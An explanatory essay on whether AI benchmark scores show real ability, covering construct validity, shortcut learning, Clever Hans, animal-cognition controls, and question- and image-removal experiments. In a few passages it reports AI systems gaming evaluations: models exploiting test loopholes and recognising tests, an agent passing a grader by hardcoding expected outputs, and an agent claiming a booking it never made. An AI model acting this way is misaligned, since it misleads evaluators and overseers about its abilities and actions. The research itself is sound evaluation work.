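# When an AI passes a human-designed test by a route no human would use

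## What a test score is taken to show

An AI benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions. In others, the system has to repair a faulty program or deal with a customer who wants a refund. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to follow progress in the field, and regulators have started to rely on them. Most readers of these scores want to learn something broader, such as whether a model can reason or could help somebody build a weapon.

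Test designers usually have in mind a particular way of solving each item, called the intended route, and they read a correct answer as a sign that the system used it. An unintended route is any other way of getting the item marked correct, whether or not the method is sound. A shortcut is an unintended route that works on the test but fails when conditions change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists two related changes among the main developments of the preceding year. Models more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, and they more often tell a test apart from real use.

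A grader decides whether an answer passes. It can be a program, another model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out the trade-offs. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they reject good answers that don't match the expected pattern. Models handle free-form work better, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human judgement. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are the slowest and most expensive option.

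Grading gets harder when the system under test is an AI agent, a system that not only answers but also runs code, browses the web, observes the results and adapts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that wraps around the model, calls its tools and keeps it running in a loop. An agent's score is therefore a score for both parts together. The score also depends on whether the grader checks the actual outcome or only the transcript, the full log of what the agent wrote and did, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Graders can also mark good work as a failure. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model was marked as failing a flight-booking test after it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better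 solution than the test's designers had foreseen.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Developers connect the results to dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or government has said extra safeguards must follow. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents setting such thresholds in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

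### From the score to the ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, and the distinction also applies to machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can score well without competence by cheating, or fail despite competence because of panic. A language model can also fail despite competence, for example when testers leave it no room to write out the intermediate steps a problem needs.

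When an AI passes a test, people often infer that it has the ability being tested, without noticing that this is an inference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers credit a model with a general ability to reason mathematically because it does well on a mathematics benchmark. That general ability is a construct, meaning something the designers want the test to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so designers choose tasks to stand in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct. Speed at sudoku, for instance, is easy to measure but a poor guide to intelligence.

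In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish between claims about criteria and claims about constructs. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as the share of questions from a given linear algebra textbook that an AI system answers correctly. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, can only be measured indirectly. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might claim that it will also do well on the textbook questions, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The second claim requires a much larger inference from the same evidence, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores provide little evidence about any of these.

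The further a claim goes beyond the test score, the more evidence it needs. If the claim is about what the test measured, the testers have to show that the items cover the subject and that the result holds in the settings where people will rely on it. If it is about a different measurable outcome, someone should show that the score predicts that outcome. If it is about a construct, the score should also agree with other measures of the same ability and should not simply reflect a different ability, such as memory. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find fair support for the claim that a high scorer can answer questions of that type. They find much less support for the claim that it has a general ability to reason, because the evidence published with the benchmark does not include comparisons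 with other tests of reasoning or establish whether a high score comes from reasoning or from memorised knowledge.

Salaudeen and colleagues draw on the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some measurement theorists instead treat validity as a property of the test itself, but Cronbach and Meehl's view helps in thinking about unintended routes. Someone who only needs chemistry questions answered has little reason to care how a model gets them right, provided its method keeps working on the questions they will ask, but someone who infers scientific reasoning from the same answers has to care. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, so these inferences can also have legal consequences.

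### Four kinds of unintended route

The simplest kind of shortcut relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the test items but not elsewhere. Suppose the correct options on a multiple-choice exam are worded more carefully than the wrong ones, so that the longest option is usually right. A model that always picks the longest option passes without using the question, but it fails the next exam if the options there are similar in length. Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, relied on a similar cue.

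A model can also pass because the answers have leaked or because the scoring has a gap. Benchmark questions appear online, developers train models on online text, and a model may then reproduce an answer from its training data. Researchers call this contamination. An example of a scoring gap is a grader that checks a program against five known inputs. An agent can pass by submitting a program that returns the five expected outputs and computes nothing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats exploits like this as cheating.

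Other unintended routes are good methods that no human would use. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition, but a different one from the procedure people use. The model can solve new sums, which a table of memorised sums could not do. They would call the model competent at addition, but not the table.

The last kind arises in safety tests, where designers want to measure a disposition, or how a model tends to behave. A model can behave well on the test for reasons unrelated to that disposition. For example, BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. An unbiased model should choose this answer, but so may a model with many stereotypes if it reasons carefully about what the passage supports.

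Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a pattern that fits this worry. The ranking on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias. However, a pattern across many models can't show why any one of them answered well. Bias benchmarks also agree poorly with each other, so BBQ's weak match with the rest is weaker evidence against it as a measure of bias than it may seem.

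### How far a pass should move an estimate

Some invented numbers show what unintended routes do to the inference. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model has the ability, a prior probability of 0.5, and a competent model passes the test 90% of the time. The value of a pass then depends on one more figure, the rate at which models without the ability pass anyway. Call that rate *f*. Bayes' rule gives

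P(competent | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *f*)

When *f* is 0.1, this is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. When *f* is 0.6, it is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.60. In a group of 1,000 such models, half of them competent, 450 competent models pass in either case, along with 50 incompetent models when *f* is 0.1 and 300 when it is 0.6.

| Rate at which incompetent models pass (*f*) | Chance of competence after a pass | Chance of competence after a failure |
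|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As more incompetent models pass, a failure also becomes weaker evidence, as the right-hand column shows. Once they pass as often as competent models, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about competence. Adding more items of the same design does not help much, because it reduces the effect of luck but not of shortcuts. If a second test were independent of the first, a second pass at *f* = 0.6 would raise the estimate from 0.60 to about 0.69. But if both tests have the same flaw, a model that passed the first by picking the longest option will pass the second the same way, and the estimate will stay at about 0.60.

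Part of *f* is easy to estimate. Blind guessing on a four-option exam earns a quarter of the marks on average, and designers can calculate how often it would reach the pass mark. They can also estimate the contribution of a shortcut they suspect by building a control condition, a version of the test in which that one shortcut no longer works. But *f* covers every route open to a model without the ability, including routes nobody has thought of, and designers can't build controls or estimate rates for those. An estimate of *f* that includes only the known routes is therefore a lower bound, and the 0.90 calculated from it is an upper bound.

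The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which models are competent. The model that adds by a general but alien procedure belongs among the competent models that passed if its procedure counts as addition, and among the false passes if it does not. Better estimates of *f* cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as addition.

### What benchmark designers define and justify

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, acknowledges in its 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. The fullest survey of what benchmark designers currently do is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2018 to 2024,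 for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 articles. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose 445 for full review. For each article, the reviewers recorded what the designers wanted to measure, which tasks and scoring they used, and what they claimed from the results.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about two in five benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. In its short summaries, the team says that about half lacked a clear definition, apparently because it counts contested definitions as unclear. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world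 tasks.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure it and nothing else, choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Several of these steps would block or expose particular unintended routes. Keeping some items private guards against leaked answers. Representative sampling guards against quirks of the source. For example, AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on them does not predict success with larger numbers. Error analysis can reveal that models fail for reasons unrelated to the construct, but it is less useful against unintended routes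 than it looks, because correct answers reached by those routes never appear among the errors.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on problems of that type, though they think contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful about extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", which moves from a criterion to a construct.

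The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same article averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers only what designers wrote down, and a benchmark with a careful definition and a full justification can still be passed by a route its designers missed.

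The model rankings that Desai and colleagues collected can be used to check whether benchmarks measure separate constructs, without relying on what their designers wrote. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Part of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge may come from a single general ability that raises a model's scores on everything, which the analysis did not separate out. That would not explain the effect of format, which is not part of the ability the designers set out to measure.

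## Experiments with animals that passed tests in unexpected ways

Animal psychologists saw their subjects pass tests in unintended ways long before anyone tested a language model. A horse or a pigeon can't explain how it reached an answer, so researchers use control conditions to find out. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate language models should adopt the same practices.

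### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten spent four years teaching a horse named Hans arithmetic using elementary school methods. Hans tapped his answers with a hoof, and he seemed to add, read, know the calendar and analyse musical chords. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined him. At one demonstration, one member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand. The commission signed a report saying that they had found no tricks and had also ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind.

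Stumpf then went back with two colleagues to look for an explanation by experiment. One of them, Oskar Pfungst, describes in *Clever Hans* how they gave the horse each kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

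| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans could not add, yet he got 29 of 31 sums right on von Osten's version of the test, which shows how well a subject without the ability could do on it. Even the stricter version once failed to keep the answers from Hans. He named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew the answers to those four.

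To test whether Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the difference.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had given a less clear result. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which puts the score without sight at about 53% and makes it look as if the horse didn't need visual signs.

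Pfungst eventually spotted the signal in von Osten himself. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly raised their heads a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst had been getting correct answers this way before he noticed that he was signalling too.

Pfungst then made the head movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. The earlier comparisons had shown only that Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer. Pfungst could now produce any answer he liked, right or wrong, which showed that the head movement alone was enough to determine Hans's answer.

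### Pictures memorised instead of matched

In a matching-to-sample task, an animal sees a sample picture and then has to pick the same picture from several options. In 1967 D. N. Farrer trained three chimpanzees on a version with four options, and they got more than 90% right. They still chose correctly when he left the sample out. Each set of options always appeared in the same arrangement with the same right answer, and the chimpanzees had learned which picture to press in each display instead of comparing the options with the sample. Their scores fell when he faded out parts of a display or replaced the symbols with their mirror images.

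Accounts differ on how many displays the monkeys had memorised. *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) gives 24, while *Position* gives 17.

Bruner and his co-workers found the same thing in monkeys. They trained 21 monkeys on 40 fixed two-option displays. Eleven memorised the displays and ten compared the pictures. Both groups needed about the same number of trials to learn the task, so neither scores nor speed of learning would have shown which method a monkey used. All five monkeys trained on only 10 displays memorised them. One animal with long practice learned 200 four-option displays so well that it scored 98% with no sample in view.

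The remedy was counterbalancing, which means showing every version of each display, so that each picture is correct equally often and in each position. None of the 13 monkeys that trained only on counterbalanced displays in shuffled order showed signs of memorising. The monkeys that had been memorising switched to real matching when Bruner and colleagues moved them to the counterbalanced set, and they became as accurate as the others. They could learn to match but hadn't needed to, so a control that exposes a shortcut doesn't show that the subject is incapable of the intended route. When the experimenters counterbalanced only some of the displays, the same animal would match on those and rely on memory for the rest, so a single score could combine results from both routes.

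### Closing off one cue after another

Sometimes no single control is enough. Suppose a monkey has to tell three dots from five. Five dots usually cover more of the card, so the monkey could compare the total black area. If the experimenter keeps that area constant, the dots in the larger group have to be smaller, and the monkey could go by their size. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace faced this problem in 2000 when they studied rhesus monkeys' sense of number. According to *Position*, they used seven sets of stimuli, each designed to rule out a different way of succeeding without number.

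According to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, no single display can hold every non-numerical feature constant, so researchers have to control one feature after another and check that the animal responds the same way throughout. The monkeys passed these checks, and they also put groups of five to nine items in order after training only on groups of one to four. *1 &lt; 2 and 2 &lt; 3* also mentions that researchers failed to teach a monkey the arbitrary order three, one, four, two. An animal that was memorising a list of pictures should have found that order no harder than the natural one. However, this was only one monkey, and training can fail for many reasons.

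How an animal passes a test can depend on the test as much as on the animal. In 2008 Kent Bodily and his colleagues gave pigeons a matching task and varied the number of pictures. The birds memorised associations when the set had 24 pictures, but with larger sets, of up to 768, they switched to a general rule that also worked for new pictures. The procedure and the type of picture stayed the same. An experimenter who had used only the small set might have concluded that pigeons can't learn the rule.

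Researchers test a bird on pictures it has never seen to decide which route it is using. In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007) set strict conditions for this test. The new pictures must be unlike the training pictures and should not be repeated, because an animal can learn quickly during the test itself. The bird should also score as well on new pictures as on familiar ones. If guessing gives 50% and a pigeon gets 90% on familiar pictures but 70% on new ones, it may be using the rule part of the time, or it may be responding to similarities between the old and new pictures.

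An animal may pass a test with new stimuli by treating them as similar to familiar ones. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes pigeons that learned to match red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. Once researchers took into account that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green, the result no longer looked like evidence of a general idea of sameness.

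### What errors reveal

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, describe the difficulty behind all these cases as a many-to-one problem. Many different processes can produce the same behaviour, so one can't infer the process from the behaviour. They contrast success testing, which checks whether the subject solves the problem, with signature testing. The latter examines the pattern of the subject's errors, biases and limits, because two processes that give the same right answers often go wrong in different places.

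Hans's mistakes were evidence of how he produced his answers. He was often wrong by exactly one, which onlookers took for a slip in counting. Pfungst found that these errors depended on when the questioner moved his head, which was Hans's signal to stop. A slightly late signal produced one tap too many, and an early one produced one too few. Sometimes Hans stopped his hoof in mid-air, as if he had caught his own mistake, but this also depended on the signal's timing.

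*Columban Simulation Project 2.0* (Scarf and Colombo, 2020) starts from an experiment of the 1980s in which psychologists taught pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the psychologists put the box in one corner and hung the banana in another, a pigeon pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. A chimpanzee had done much the same decades earlier, and people had credited it with insight. Both animals succeeded, but the psychologists collected almost no other evidence that could show whether they had succeeded for the same reasons.

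In tests of number, Brannon and Terrace's monkeys scored 74% on pairs of new numbers, and pigeons with similar training scored 73.6%. Both species also showed two patterns found in people. They were faster and more accurate when the two numbers were further apart (the distance effect), and their performance depended on the ratio between the numbers as well as the gap (Weber's law), which makes comparing one with two easier than comparing eight with nine. Scarf and Colombo infer that pigeons and primates handle number by the same kind of mechanism, although the pigeons took well over a year to learn shorter lists than the monkeys had learned in months.

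The error pattern supports a stronger inference than the scores alone, since a shortcut based on the look of particular cards would be unlikely to produce errors that follow Weber's law. But different processes can produce the same pattern. Anything that represents quantities imprecisely, whether a pigeon, a person or a worn kitchen scale, will confuse close quantities more often than distant ones. A shared pattern rules out processes that would have produced a different one, but it is weaker evidence the more rival processes could also have produced it.

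### Morgan's canon and the word "functional"

Many animal psychologists have followed Morgan's canon, a rule the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down in the 1890s, when several explanations fit the same behaviour. Under the canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. A researcher who follows it would assume that Farrer's chimpanzees were memorising until a control ruled that out. People who see an animal behave impressively tend to imagine what they would have been thinking in its place, and the canon guards against this.

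One objection to being cautious about crediting animals with thought is that it guards only against overestimating them. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts how the reaction against cases like Clever Hans developed into behaviourism, and how psychologists then underestimated animals for decades. Behaviourists tried to explain behaviour without mentioning thoughts. Gibbons, for instance, seemed unable to use tools when the tools lay on flat ground, because gibbons live in trees and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. They succeeded once somebody hung the tools from a branch.

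Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give a similar example with dogs, which did badly on a test of whether they keep track of hidden objects. The experimenters had moved the reward in a container, and the dogs were following the container. Later studies with other methods suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and his co-authors want AI researchers to watch for tests that underestimate an ability as well as tests that overestimate it. Language models have done badly at sums with long numbers partly because they receive text in chunks of several characters, and they do much better when testers reduce that problem.

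The canon also depends on knowing which faculty is the lower one, and the lower faculty does not always give the simpler explanation. Rote memory ranks low on traditional scales of mental faculties, but using it to explain how the monkey got 200 displays right requires 200 separate associations, whereas a single matching rule would also explain it. By removing the sample, the experimenters established that the monkey had relied on rote memory. The ranking is even less clear for language models, because they can store far more text than any person, and recall may be easier for them than a short calculation.

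Another complaint is that researchers who apply the canon draw a conclusion from a lack of evidence. If nobody has yet run the experiment that distinguishes two explanations, a researcher can say so and leave the question open, as Katz and colleagues recommend for comparisons between species.

Biologists put the word "functional" before the name of an ability when an animal's behaviour fits it but the mechanism is unknown. Adult meerkats, for example, bring injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional teaching" because most definitions of teaching require the teacher to have some idea of what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown that meerkats do. *Position* proposes the same label for language models. A model that passes tests about other people's beliefs would have a "functional theory of mind" until better controls or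 evidence about its workings justify dropping the adjective.

Hans the horse did functional arithmetic when he could see the questioner. The label "functional" describes his behaviour, not the mechanism behind it, but it doesn't specify the conditions under which the behaviour holds.

### A test of GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues draw five principles from the practice of animal research. Evaluators should design controls as if trying to disprove their own interpretation, vary the materials, and study how a subject fails as well as how often. They should say whether a claim concerns behaviour or the mechanism behind it. They should also give the subject a fair chance by fitting the test to what it can perceive and do, as the person who hung up the gibbons' tools did.

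The researchers tested the principles on transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Scientists have studied this ability in animals from rats to wasps. The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the scores are now historical.

In most versions, the prompt listed six neighbouring pairs from a ranking of seven items and then asked about one pair. The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in reverse order, or random strings of characters. One version instead followed the procedure used with animals, in which the subject sees two items at a time, picks one and learns only whether the choice was correct. The items in this version were unrelated words, with nothing like "bigger than" to connect them. GPT-4o learned each neighbouring pair within three to five attempts, and then had to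 choose between words that had never appeared together.

| Version of the task | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Simple questions (A or C, B or D) | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Learning by trial and feedback | 40% (about chance) |

When the list follows the animals' true order of size, a model could answer from general knowledge without using the premises. On the reversed list, this would give the wrong answer nearly every time, so GPT-4o's score of 78% means that it was mostly using the premises, with some interference from general knowledge. Its 92% on random strings, where general knowledge is no help, is further evidence that it used the premises.

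Rane and colleagues go a little further than the evidence when they conclude from the drop to 40% that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. The model could usually draw the inference when the prompt stated the relation, even between meaningless strings. In the trial-based version it also had to discover that six separately learned pairs formed a ranking, and it may have failed at that step. A version that kept the trials but mentioned the ranking would help to show whether the model failed to discover the ranking or failed to draw the inference from it.

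The errors also complicate the case for signature testing. In all six conditions with a list in the prompt (three kinds of item, each with two wordings), GPT-4o was more accurate the further apart the two items were. People, monkeys and pigeons show the same pattern, called the symbolic distance effect, in this kind of task. *Position* reports no such effect in the trial-based version, probably because the scores were too low for one to appear. GPT-4o therefore shared a signature with these animals on one form of the test but guessed on another that researchers routinely use with animals. The distance effect did not show that GPT-4o had an ability as general as theirs.

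### Newer models on animal and human tasks

Newer models do much better on tasks from the animal laboratory, although neither of the two studies described here repeated the transitive-inference experiment. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments into maps made of text characters and gave 13 language models no instructions about the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with a reference value of 78.9% for rodents. In a maze that requires remembering which arms one has already visited, the best freely downloadable model succeeded 10% of the time and Opus 4.7 every time. The rodent figures allow only a rough comparison because Bugaud derived them from published learning curves under other conditions.

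One of the nine tasks shows how adapting a test for a different kind of subject can introduce an unintended way to pass it. In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and on later trials it must remember where the platform was. In the text version, a symbol marks the platform on the map. Bugaud notes that a simple program that looks for goal symbols and moves to them succeeds every time on tasks like this, but holds that a language model still needs spatial learning to use the symbol. The model does have to work out what the symbol means, but it can then read the platform's position off the map and score highly without the memory for places that the maze measures in rodents.

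*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to signature testing. The researchers had people and language models play repeated games against a computer opponent, then tested which of several mathematical models of strategy best predicted each player's sequence of choices. One strategy repeats choices that have worked. Another predicts the opponent's next move from its past moves, and a more sophisticated one also accounts for how the opponent reacts to the player's own moves. People's choices fitted the most sophisticated strategy best. In a rock-paper-scissors game, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the human players.

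Sohail and colleagues also used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. They asked some models to predict the opponent's move before choosing. This prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 points per trial, but its predictions were right less often than chance. The payoff alone would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the model had learned to anticipate its opponent. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, which may be part of the explanation.

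### Where the comparison with animals weakens

*Position* acknowledges the view that language models differ too much from any animal for these methods to be worthwhile, but replies that the methods already work for species as different as bees and apes. That is a good reason to borrow the experimental designs, since a control that removes the sample works the same way no matter what is choosing, but a weaker reason to borrow the interpretations. Pigeons and monkeys share ancestors and have nervous systems built from similar cells, so when they make the same errors, a common mechanism is a reasonable guess. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and may pick up human patterns of error from it without the process that causes them in people.

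Models are in some respects easier to study than animals. Researchers can record and alter the computation inside a model while it answers, in far more detail than they can in a living brain. They can also run it as often as they like. Sohail and colleagues used 2,099 runs of language models and 251 people. A model can also start each run with no memory of the last one, which avoids a problem Bruner and colleagues had with their monkeys. To keep the monkeys working on the trials without a sample, they had to punish wrong choices, which encouraged the memorising they were trying to detect. However, thousands of runs are repeated measurements of the same few models, so they reduce the effect of chance but provide little evidence about models that nobody has run.

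The most awkward difference between testing animals and testing language models is contamination, because a model may have been trained on text about its own test. Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z because models have biases about the familiar game. Such precautions can become less effective once researchers publish them, because they can end up in the next model's training data, together with an explanation of the shortcut they were meant to detect. Brannon and Terrace, by contrast, could show their seven sets of stimuli to the next monkey and learn as much as they had from the first.

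## Experiments that change or remove parts of the test

When Farrer took the sample picture away, he discovered how his chimpanzees were passing the test. AI researchers run similar experiments on models. They delete or alter part of a test, run it again and compare the scores. Some of the best-known experiments used image-recognition systems of the late 2010s.

### Shortcuts in image models

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and his colleagues studied a program that was good at finding horses in a standard collection of photographs. They calculated how much each region of a picture contributed to the program's answer. In many horse pictures, the decisive region was a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers removed it, the program no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the program labelled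 the car a horse.

John Zech and his colleagues found a similar problem in medicine in 2018. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia and one where about 1% did. A network could also identify an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting the images by hospital system alone would have scored about 0.86 on a measure of diagnostic accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals and about 0.82 on images from a third system. The drop is consistent with the network relying partly on signs of the hospital rather than signs of the disease, although the third system's patients and equipment also differed.

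Robert Geirhos and his colleagues gathered cases like these in 2020 under the name shortcut learning. They illustrated the idea with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to different corners, they found that the network was going by position and ignoring shape.

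Training favours such cues because it adjusts a network to make fewer errors on labelled examples. Shape and position predicted the label equally well in the star pictures, so a network that used either one made no errors for training to correct. Which feature a network learns depends largely on which it can extract more easily, and for this network that was position. An ordinary test set doesn't expose the problem because designers usually draw it from the same collection as the training examples, so it contains the same cue.

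The same thing happens in newer systems that combine language and vision. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a video model on 10,000 questions written from the same templates as VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them, which suggests that it had mostly learned about the questions. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 extends the argument to developers, who also look for the easiest way to raise a score. On this view, a benchmark measures the easiest way to improve on it, which may not be the ability it is named after.

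### Taking away the question or the image

In a removal experiment, a researcher deletes a part of every test item that the intended route requires, such as the question in a multiple-choice exam, and gives the otherwise unchanged test to the same models. If the models score near chance, they found no way around the missing part. If they score well above chance, something in the remaining material points to the right answers.

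In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three exams. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on complete questions in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and exam, but in only 15 when the models had the options alone.

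Those models had not been trained to answer without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this and tested it on items not used in training.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the options alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
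| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro's designers used a language model to write extra wrong answers, raising the number of options from four to ten. This made lucky guesses rarer, but the shortcut score went up slightly. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the correct one easier to pick out. They also tested GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. Other researchers had made it because models could answer too many HellaSwag items without the question. Untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when given only the options, but the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

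Researchers test image benchmarks by leaving out the image. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this when they built *MMMU-Pro* from MMMU, a set of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images. Text-only models could answer some of the MMMU questions, so the researchers had four such models try each question ten times without the image, and dropped the questions that at least three of the models usually got right. They also raised the number of options from four to ten, and GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0%.

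That filter could only catch questions that the models of 2024 could answer without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models the four-option version of the filtered questions without the images, and didn't tell them that any were missing. The models got nearly half of the questions right, where chance is about 25%. The researchers then removed every question that any of the three had answered correctly without the image, and recalculated the models' ordinary scores on the remaining 428 of 1,730 questions.

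| Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

The loss of three-quarters of the questions is less serious than it looks, because at least one of three models guessing independently among four options would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). The last column is also fairly reassuring, because a model that ignored the images should have done badly on those questions.

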